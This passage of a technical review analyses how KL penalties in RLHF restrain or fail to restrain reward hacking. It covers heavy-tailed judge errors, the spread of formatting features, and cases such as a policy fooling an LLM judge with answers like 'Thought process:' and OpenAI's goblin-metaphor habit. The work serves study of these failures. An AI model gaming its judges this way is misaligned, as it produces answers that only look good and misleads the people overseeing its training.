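The table shows the highest rate a feature can reach with 2 nats of KL divergence, and with the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used as a target. I calculated both from the two-outcome floor.

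| Base rate | Highest rate with 2 nats | Highest rate with 8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 11% | 42% |
| The optimized string (1 in 10^582) | 0.15% | 0.6% |

A KL penalty protects less against features with higher base rates, but its protection is far from complete even for rare ones. With a KL budget of 2 nats, a policy could use a one-in-a-million phrase in almost a fifth of its responses. If the phrase were a thousand times rarer, the limit would fall only to 11%, because the KL divergence needed for a given rate of use grows with the logarithm of the phrase's rarity. The optimized string differs because its improbability accumulates over 133 tokens.

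These limits assume that the policy uses its whole KL budget on one feature. A fixed β restricts rare features more tightly. With β at 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5 points, the optimal policy would use a one-in-a-million phrase in only 0.015% of responses, compared with 94% for opening praise that has a base rate of 10%. To appear in half of all responses, a rare feature with base rate p needs a bonus of about β · log(1/p). At the same β, the required bonus is 0.22 points for the praise opener, 1.4 for the one-in-a-million phrase and 134 for the optimized string.

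Rare features are also less likely to turn up during training. If a phrase appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses, a sample of 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of containing it even once. The policy can still learn the feature in stages if the judge rewards partial versions that are more common.

Whether a given β is large enough depends on the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, evaluated the policies, they showed similar reward hacking at every setting. This is consistent with exploits whose bonus is well above the threshold, though a larger β might have stopped them.

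A larger β also holds back improvements. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made exploits less common among the rewarded responses. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the policy close to the reference model's mix of rewarded responses, which was worse than the mix training would have reached without it.

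### Heavy and light tails

A rare exploit can still raise the penalized reward if the judge's error is large enough to outweigh the KL penalty for the exploit's rarity. Whether such errors exist depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed.

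If a judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, which has light tails, then always writing responses with errors above 10 points requires 53 nats of KL divergence, and errors above 100 points require about 5,000. If the errors instead exceed x points with probability 1/x³, which is a heavy tail, the same thresholds require 6.9 and 13.8 nats. Each additional 6.9 nats then makes the error ten times larger, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty at any β.

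A policy can benefit from such errors without exploiting them often. If the second judge overrated 1% of the policy's responses by more than 1,000 points, the average score would rise by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it overrated 0.01% of them by more than 100,000 points, the average would still rise by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed score. For any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that does this with a KL divergence near zero is on average almost no better than the reference model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

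The result is much more encouraging when the judge's error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β points. Half the gain in score is then real improvement, and halving β doubles that improvement.

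El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also conclude that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

### How likely the heavy-tailed failure is

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve true quality. They worry more about a hard cap on KL divergence, because once the score is large, making a policy's rare exploits more extreme can raise the score more under the cap than improving its ordinary answers.

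*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, an informal version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, warned that such a policy would be hard to recognize because it would behave like the reference model almost all the time. A commenter objected that the policy would have to encounter the extreme scores during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The post originally called detection "impossible" but now calls it "difficult".

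Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to tell us much about responses much rarer than one in 16,000. A model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so the practical question is whether its errors behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach.

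In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerated the extremes. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy drifted, while a stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. But the transformation also weakened the penalty relative to the reward, because at the eighth power a score of 2 becomes 256, while the penalty coefficient β stayed at 1. The collapse therefore can't be attributed entirely to the shape of the tail.

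In a second experiment, the researchers trained a policy to attack a reward model with unusual token sequences. The KL-penalized policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. Heavy tails can therefore appear under deliberate attack even if a reward model's scores look light-tailed on ordinary text. But this setup was easier to exploit than normal training because it passed the policy's token IDs straight to the reward model and left out the prompt.

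### Rare large errors and common small ones

Catastrophic Goodhart requires rare, enormous errors, but the praise opener is a common feature that earns a bonus of only half a point. Because this error is bounded, it has no heavy tail.

The results about light-tailed error and about features that add little KL divergence can therefore both apply to the same policy. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus 0.5 points for opening with praise, and praise is unrelated to quality. If true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and β is 0.1, the optimal policy improves true quality by 0.4 points, or two standard deviations. It also opens 94% of its responses with praise. The total KL divergence is about 4 nats, split almost equally between the two changes.

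The remedies also differ. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the bonus for praise is already bounded. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, and this largely prevented the collapse in their experiments. But Rényi divergence of any order is 2.30 nats, the same as KL divergence, for a policy that always opens with praise and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, because such a policy makes every response with praise more likely by the same factor.

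### When style and quality are correlated

The reassuring theorem assumes that the judge's error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be violated in practice. Stylistic features can violate it because they can be correlated with quality. Thorough answers tend to have more headers, and answers that open with praise may be more likely to agree with a user's mistake.

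*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the judge's score into true quality and a spurious feature. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each quality level by two factors. One increases with quality, and the other depends on how strongly responses at that level tend to show the spurious feature. If the feature is equally common at every quality level, the second factor is constant and cancels out. Otherwise, rewarding the feature also changes the quality of the responses.

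That change can be an improvement. Suppose half the reference model's answers are thorough, and headers appear in 18% of the thorough answers and 2% of the others. If the judge rewards only headers, raising them from 10% to 94% of responses also raises the share of thorough answers from 50% to about 87%. On other prompts, such as requests for a single fact, headers might be more common in padded answers, and the same bonus would make the responses worse. A developer who checked only the average correlation would miss this difference between prompts.

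The correlation can also remove the theorem's guarantee. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the case where quality and error follow a joint normal distribution. If quality varies more than the error, selecting for high scores raises quality whatever the correlation. But suppose the error has four times the variance of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it. By the same formula, quality then falls by a quarter of a point on average for each additional point of score, although both tails are light.

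Optimization can exploit a judge's errors even when they don't favor bad responses on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, with the errors averaging zero at every level of quality. With enough optimization, nearly all the top scores belong to middling responses with errors that raise their scores, so true quality stops improving at the upper edge of that middle range.

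Kwa and colleagues suggest that this general kind of dependence explains the overoptimization Gao and colleagues observed, since independent, light-tailed errors would not produce it. They also acknowledge that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy tails that the open models lack.

### How much true reward a faulty judge loses

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact expression for the harm done by a judge's errors under a KL penalty. They compare the optimal policy for a perfect judge with the optimal policy for a faulty one at the same β. Let r* be the true reward and N the faulty judge's error. Their result can be rewritten as

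loss of true reward = − Cov( r*, exp(N/β) ) / E[ exp(N/β) ]

where the covariance and the average are over the perfect judge's policy. Dividing the error by β inside an exponential means that a small β can greatly magnify a modest error.

If the error is independent of true reward, the covariance and the loss are both zero, even if the faulty judge has led to praise in nearly every response. Suppose instead that the perfect judge's policy opens with praise 10% of the time, and that those responses have a true reward 0.3 points lower than the rest. If the faulty judge adds 0.5 points for praise, the loss is about 0.02 points with β at 1 and 0.25 points with β at 0.1. Lowering β further can't raise the loss above 0.27 points, because praise is a single yes-or-no feature and can't appear in more than 100% of responses.

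Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the typical size of the judge's error on the reference model's responses. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the paper's formula for bounded rewards gives a constant of nearly 5 billion. The theorem shows that a sufficiently accurate judge is safe, but at ordinary values of β it offers no useful guarantee for a judge with small errors.

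Training on comparisons can allow this sort of error. If people only compared helpful answers with other helpful answers, and refusals with other refusals, the reward model could add any fixed bonus to all the helpful answers and still fit every comparison equally well. The same would apply to headers if both responses in every pair had them or both lacked them. The reward model could then learn an arbitrary bonus for headers even if every comparison were labeled correctly.

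The paper's other main result is a way to predict the largest achievable gain in score, and the KL divergence it requires, from the reference model's responses alone. In tests on summarization and safety, about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough for a reliable estimate. A sample of that size would contain around 100 examples of a feature with a 10% base rate, so a developer could use it to predict how common a low-KL feature like this would become. The sample would almost certainly contain no example of an exploit that appears in one response in a million.

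Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce the loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models, provided the models' errors average to zero. They leave systematic biases to future work. Five of the six open models that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested in 2024 clearly preferred bold text, and averaging their scores would preserve much of that preference.

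## Evidence from controlled training runs

Most of the figures so far describe an ideal policy that reaches the optimum of the training objective. To show that a real policy behaves the same way, a study would need to report how often the feature appeared before and after training, the total KL divergence, and how much of that total the feature accounts for. None of the six studies in this section reports all three.

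If opening praise rose from 10% to 95% of responses with a total KL divergence of 3 nats from the reference model, the run would strongly support the argument. At 60 nats, the same rise would show only that the judge favored praise, because a policy that far from the reference model could have changed in almost any way. The feature's share of the total KL divergence would show how much of the policy's change it accounted for.

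Dividing the two-outcome floor, which is calculated from the rates, by the total gives a minimum for that share. The reinforcement learning runs below don't give a total that can be matched to a feature's rate, but the calculation is possible for best-of-n sampling because its KL divergence has a known upper limit.

### Lists under reinforcement learning

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found one of the clearest increases in a formatting feature. Their reference model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on the preferred responses from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They trained the policy with PPO against reward models that had learned from comparisons in the same dataset. About 8% of the dataset's responses were in list form. With β at 0.05, lists rose to roughly 50% of the policy's responses.

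The 8% figure applied to both preferred and rejected responses, so the annotators showed no overall preference for lists. The reward models may have learned a preference that held only for some prompts, or lists may have often occurred with something else the models rewarded, such as thoroughness.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, would prevent this kind of exploitation. They pretrained five models that differed only by random seed. Policies trained against three of the five produced lists about 50% of the time, and so did a policy trained against the average score of all five.

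The ensemble helped with other errors but did not remove the preference for lists, because most of the models shared it. Using their smallest reward models, the researchers lowered β from 0.1 to 0.025 and scored the resulting policies with a much larger one. The average score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for policies trained against a single model, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 for those trained against the average of five.

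If the reference model used lists as often as the responses it learned from, raising the share of responses with lists from 8% to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.61 nats. The estimate is not very sensitive to that assumption. The minimum would be 0.94 nats with a base rate of 4% and 0.34 nats with a base rate of 15%.

The total divergence in these runs was much higher. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the reference model than best-of-n did, and their largest best-of-n setting for this task, 32 samples, can diverge from it by at most 2.5 nats. The increase in lists could therefore have been a small part of the total, and the run doesn't show that lists would have spread under a small KL budget.

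The judge's preference for lists could have been weak. By the odds formula, a bonus of 0.12 points for lists would raise the share of responses with lists from 8% to 50% in an ideal policy with β at 0.05. For comparison, picking the best of 32 responses raised the average score from reward models of the same size by about 1.6 points.

With the same bonus, the ideal policy would use lists in 12% of responses at β = 0.3 and in 92% at β = 0.025. The researchers trained policies at both settings but reported the list rate only for β = 0.05. Counting the lists in the other policies' responses would test these predictions and show how much a stronger penalty reduces list use.

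The same paper reports changes in two summarization tasks. Policies trained for overall quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers chose these cases because the changes were dramatic, so these examples don't indicate how often features change this much.

### Bold text and lists under DPO and PPO

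Zhang and colleagues, whose paired tests measured judges' preferences for bold text and lists, also trained policies against a reward model they had deliberately biased. As before, they added pairs that favored bold text (0.7%) and pairs that favored lists (1.4%) to its training data. The resulting reward model preferred bold text in 83% of paired tests and lists in 80%.

The policies all started from a version of Llama 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The researchers trained them in three ways:

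- **Offline DPO** sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. β was 0.1.
- **Iterative DPO** split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000. Each round used new responses from the latest policy, which also became the new reference model.
- **PPO** scored the policy's own responses throughout training, with β initially at 0.01.

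The table shows the share of responses with each feature, and the floor in nats for reaching that share from the starting model.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Floor for bold text | Floor for lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 0.74 | 0.09 |

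Under the two online methods, which train on new responses from the current policy, bold text went from about one response in 270 to about one in four. Neither feature came close to appearing in every response. Each of these changes is possible with less than 1 nat of KL divergence, but the paper doesn't report the divergence, so the actual figures could be far higher.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods amplify format biases more than offline ones, because the policy keeps generating new responses and learning which ones the judge rewards. But iterative DPO changed its reference model after every round, which complicates the comparison. As the previous sections showed, a policy can drift much further when its reference model moves with it.

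The first-round results are more informative because both versions of DPO had used the same reference model until then. After that round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy, with a third of the prompts. Its bias increased further in the next two rounds, after the reference model had changed. Fresh responses and the changing reference model could both have contributed to this increase, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

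Resets had a smaller effect than they could have. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12. If each of the three iterative rounds had done the same, bold text would have appeared in 86% of responses instead of 27%.

PPO is also hard to compare with DPO. In PPO, β sets how many points of reward-model score offset a given amount of divergence, while DPO uses only which response was preferred, not the score. A β of 0.01 in one method is therefore not simply a tenth of the penalty that 0.1 imposes in the other.

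Formatting also increased without the deliberate bias. In another offline DPO experiment, the researchers started from Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 8B, which already used bold text and lists often. They trained it against four reward models, and both features became more common in all four cases. One of the four was the reward model trained on data without these formats, which scored responses almost the same with or without lists. Lists therefore probably became more common because they accompanied something else it rewarded.

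Similar increases appear in two models that other teams trained from the same starting model as the policies in the table. One used bold text in 41.5% of responses after iterative DPO, and the other used lists in 57.4% after PPO. Their reward models were trained on larger preference datasets that did not include the pairs Zhang and colleagues added.

The best-of-n results are less favorable to the argument. The researchers sampled responses from the assistant version of Llama 3 8B and chose among them with the reward model biased toward bold text and lists. As n increased, the share of responses with bold text rose only from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the judge had scored responses only on bold text, two samples would have been enough to reach 67%.

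A preference that decides 83% of paired tests can therefore have little effect on ordinary responses, which also differ in content.

Heavier formatting did not generally mean worse answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10% for the starting model to 33% after iterative DPO. GPT-4 favors bold text, so some of this gain may come from formatting. On grade-school math problems, where formatting doesn't affect the score, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% after iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% after PPO.

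### What a stronger penalty does to length

Few studies vary the KL penalty and measure how a particular feature changes. Those that do mostly measure length. Length is easy to count, but changing it usually requires diverging from the reference model at many points in the response.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained Vicuna 7B, an open assistant model, with PPO against an ordinary reward model. It tried values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02, along with many combinations of other settings, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the original model. A larger β kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the original model and lowered its win score.

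The effect of β became marginal when the researchers also clipped the scores to a fixed range. Clipping limits how much a policy can gain from extreme scores, which leaves less for the KL penalty to restrain.

All these values of β are small. At 0.02, one extra point of score offsets 50 nats of divergence, and at 0.0025 it offsets 400. The sweep therefore shows the effect of making a weak penalty somewhat stronger, and the results might differ at a β of 0.1.

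*ODIN* also gives an example of a smaller habit, closing with an offer of more help. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty correctly answered that the sum is 8, then said it was glad to have helped and invited further questions. Its response was 69 tokens long, while a policy trained with *ODIN*'s reward model, which separates length from quality, used 18. One example doesn't establish how common the closing offer was, but a policy can add this kind of ending with a single departure from the reference model.

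In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined the relationship between length and KL divergence more directly. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β. Policies allowed to diverge far from the reference model often performed best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as divergence kept rising.

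The researchers then calculated the log ratio, the quantity that the KL divergence averages, for each summary from the DPO policies. They measured how much of the variation in log ratio between summaries could be predicted from length alone. Length predicted more of this variation in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, tightening the KL limit could remove the more complex improvements first and leave the superficial ones. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how much of the divergence is due to a single feature.

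But the share of variation in the log ratio that a feature explains can differ from its share of the KL divergence. Suppose a policy opens every response with praise, the reference model does so 10% of the time, and nothing else changes. Every response then has a log ratio of 2.30, all of it from the opener. The opener therefore accounts for all of the divergence but explains none of the variation.

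Length and the log ratio would be correlated even if the policy had no tendency to write more, because longer responses contain more tokens at which the policy and the reference model can differ. This probably doesn't explain the result for small budgets. If a policy drifted by the same amount at every token, length would predict more of the variation as the drift grew, but Rafailov and colleagues found that it predicted less.

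Adding a length correction to DPO changed the relationship between divergence and quality, but quality still fell at high divergence, possibly more than without the correction. The policies were therefore exploiting other features in addition to length.

### A collapse that the KL figure did detect

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that seems to contradict the argument. The researchers were training a policy to answer reasoning questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave one point if they matched and zero otherwise.

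The policy stopped answering the questions and wrote only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently marked as correct. Responses fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. A run that didn't collapse showed no such pattern.

The judge's error was easy to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues submitted "Thought process:" as the whole response to questions from five benchmarks, and the same judge accepted it between 67% and 91% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the whole response to 58% of the problems in one math set.

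Although this exploit takes only a few tokens, it came with a large increase in KL divergence because its base rate in the reference model is low. A reference model may often begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step", but it almost never stops there. Under a loose version of the argument, that short features need little KL divergence, the increase would have been small.

Suppose the reference model begins 10% of its responses with that sentence and ends the response immediately after it one time in a million. Always beginning with the sentence adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence, and always stopping there adds another 13.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 1.6 points, more than the single point available for a correct answer. With β at 0.01, it would be 0.16 points, so the exploit could easily be worthwhile.

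Zhao and colleagues don't give the coefficient or the size of the surge in their account of the run. If their KL figure is an average per token, part of the surge may come from the responses becoming so short. Either way, monitoring KL divergence would have warned a developer in this case. The same sentence would have added far less KL divergence at the start of a complete solution.

### A keyword that came with better answers

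The most informative rates come from *Alignment Tampering*, in which Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) measured how an irrelevant feature, the word "AI", spread after they trained a model to include it in good answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on accurate, safe responses that kept mentioning AI and on unhelpful, harmful ones that didn't. In the main version, the model mixed the two kinds mostly when the prompt contained "can you".

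GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the keyword itself.

These pairs did not show that quality was the reason for the choices. A reward model trained on them scored the response with the keyword higher in 77% of matched pairs, and the average difference across all pairs was 0.61 points in favor of the keyword. Training with PPO raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, and DPO had the same result.

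Raising keyword use from 19.4% to 100% of responses requires a KL divergence of at least 1.64 nats. The PPO runs used a β of only 0.001, so the KL penalty was very weak. But even with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.61 points would make the optimal policy use the keyword in 99% of responses.

The researchers repeated the experiment without the trigger phrase, so the model mixed the two kinds of response on all prompts. They then used best-of-n with a reward model trained in the same way. The table compares the share of responses with the keyword, the minimum KL divergence needed to reach that share, and the upper limit on the total KL divergence, with both bounds in nats. The reinforcement learning runs don't allow this comparison.

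| Samples (n) | Responses with the keyword | Floor for the keyword | Upper limit on total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.0% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 93.6% | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 97.2% | 0.66 | 1.84 |

With 16 samples, the share of responses containing the keyword rose from just under half to nearly all, while the total KL divergence from the reference model was at most 1.84 nats. The keyword's increase accounted for at least 36% of that divergence. The rest could reflect other differences between responses, including the quality the judge was supposed to reward.

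This is good evidence that a feature can become nearly universal within a small KL budget, although its base rate was high. In the version with the trigger phrase, the keyword's rate rose from 20% to 60% with the same number of samples. That increase requires a KL divergence of at least 0.38 nats, about a fifth of the upper limit.

Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four that other teams had trained on unrelated data. In matched pairs, all four preferred responses without the keyword. The keyword still became more common as n increased, because the responses that contained it were better. This confirms a prediction from the calculations about headers and bold text, that a feature can spread without being rewarded itself if it accompanies something the judge rewards.

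Best-of-16 raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2% when responses with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, but did not raise it when the two kinds of response were about equally good.

A further experiment tested whether a biased judge was enough by itself to increase use of the keyword. The researchers used PPO to train two smaller models, in which the keyword did not accompany better answers, against reward models that had learned from the biased comparisons. When each policy's win rate peaked, the share of responses containing the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

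These increases are much smaller than the odds formula implies. If β was again 0.001, a bonus of about 0.005 points would take an ideal policy from 10% to 95%. The policies had evidently not reached the optimum when their win rates peaked. When the penalty is very weak, the length of training may matter more than β.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers built the association between the keyword and quality into the model. They say whether associations this strong arise in ordinary training is an open question. Weaker ones, such as the link between headers and thoroughness, probably do.

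### How directly the studies test the claim

None of the six studies counts confident phrases or hedges before and after training, so the evidence on confident phrasing still comes from the tests of judges described earlier.

The table ranks the studies by how directly they test whether a judge-favored feature can become common at a small KL divergence.

| Rank | Study | What happened to the feature | What is known about KL | Main limitation |
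|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hahm and colleagues | Keyword: 45% to 97% with best-of-16; 19% to 100% with PPO | At most 1.84 nats for best-of-16 | The researchers built in the link between the keyword and quality |
| 2 | Eisenstein and colleagues | Lists: about 8% to about 50% | Well above best-of-n's | No total linked to the list rate |
| 3 | Zhang and colleagues | Bold text: 0.37% to 27%; lists: 27% to 56% | Not reported | Deliberately biased judge; changing reference model |
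| 4 | Rafailov and colleagues | Length: more closely tied to the log ratio at small budgets | Measured for each policy | Variation explained is not a share of KL |
| 5 | Zhao and colleagues | Openers replaced whole answers | Rose sharply | One collapsed run |
| 6 | *ODIN* | Length: grew less with a larger β | Only β varied | Length usually needs many departures |

Hahm and colleagues come first because theirs is the only study that lets us compare a feature's rate with a limit on total KL divergence, and because it includes versions in which the keyword had no link to quality. But their strongest result involves selecting responses, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may need far more divergence to reach the same rate.

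Eisenstein and colleagues rank second because they used real human comparisons and a penalty of ordinary strength, and did not plant the preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues give more precise rates for more features but report no KL figures, so their runs show only that the features spread. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher experiment, described earlier, fixed the total in advance, but it tests a different case because silence was so rare in the original model.

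None of the three studies in the lower half of the table measures a common opener or format at a known divergence.

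## A documented case: creature words in OpenAI's models

From late 2025 to spring 2026, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traced the increase to a reward used in training an optional personality. This happened by accident in a commercial product, unlike the runs in the previous section, and OpenAI needed several months to find the cause.

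### How the habit came to light

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

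The habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. No failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric had revealed it, and a single goblin in an answer could even be charming. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and a second investigation found the first real clue.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a standing instruction to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly.

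The instruction to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness explains part of the difference. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so the company suspected that training for the personality was amplifying them.

### Finding the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with these words higher, in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

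That percentage is a share of datasets, not of response pairs, and it doesn't show how large the bonus was. The comparison is also less controlled than a paired-removal test, because a response that mentions a goblin probably also has more jokes and livelier metaphors, which the reward was supposed to favor.

OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The word could have spread even if the reward favored only playfulness, just as Hahm and colleagues' keyword spread when it accompanied better answers. The bonus could also have been small, since by the odds formula, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 points makes a rare word about 2.7 times as common.

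### Spread to other responses

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion in responses with and without the instruction. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

The exact solution of the training objective treats each prompt separately, so a bonus on Nerdy prompts would not change the ideal policy's responses to other prompts. But a real policy uses the same network for every prompt, and an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. If training raised the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount in every context, its frequency would rise by the same proportion in each, as OpenAI observed.

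A KL penalty would discourage this spread, because there is no bonus on the ordinary prompts to offset it. But the effect would be weak where the word is rare, because at low rates the KL divergence needed for a given relative increase is roughly proportional to the base rate.

The figures from the released product were less uniform. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reported OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, in which goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These percentages don't necessarily contradict the training samples, since they compare two releases and depend on what people asked. But they suggest the habit persisted most where it suited the requested style. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test transfer more directly,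 but OpenAI does not report having done so.

### The training loop and the remedies

The habit could also spread from one training run to another. Developers often reuse a model's responses in later supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly rewarded responses contain goblins, the next model learns to imitate them before its own reinforcement learning begins. It then writes more such responses, which may also become training examples.

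OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Once the reference model has been trained on such examples, a KL penalty does little to discourage the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the instruction that had first encouraged it.

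OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, where employees noticed the problem immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction prohibited any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This suppressed the words without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction.

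### What a KL figure would have registered

OpenAI's written account gives neither the share of responses that contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1 nor any KL figure, so the divergence can only be illustrated. Suppose, hypothetically, that the word appeared in 0.1% of the reference model's responses. A 175% increase would take it to 0.275%. The two-outcome floor for that change is

0.00275 · log(2.75) + 0.99725 · log(0.99725/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats per response.

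The result depends on the assumed base rate, but not enough to make the change conspicuous. For a rare word that becomes 2.75 times as common, the floor in nats is about equal to the base rate, so it would be 0.01 nats if the word started in 1% of responses and 0.0001 nats if it started in 0.01%. With β at 0.1, the penalty for going from 0.1% to 0.275% would be 0.0001 points.

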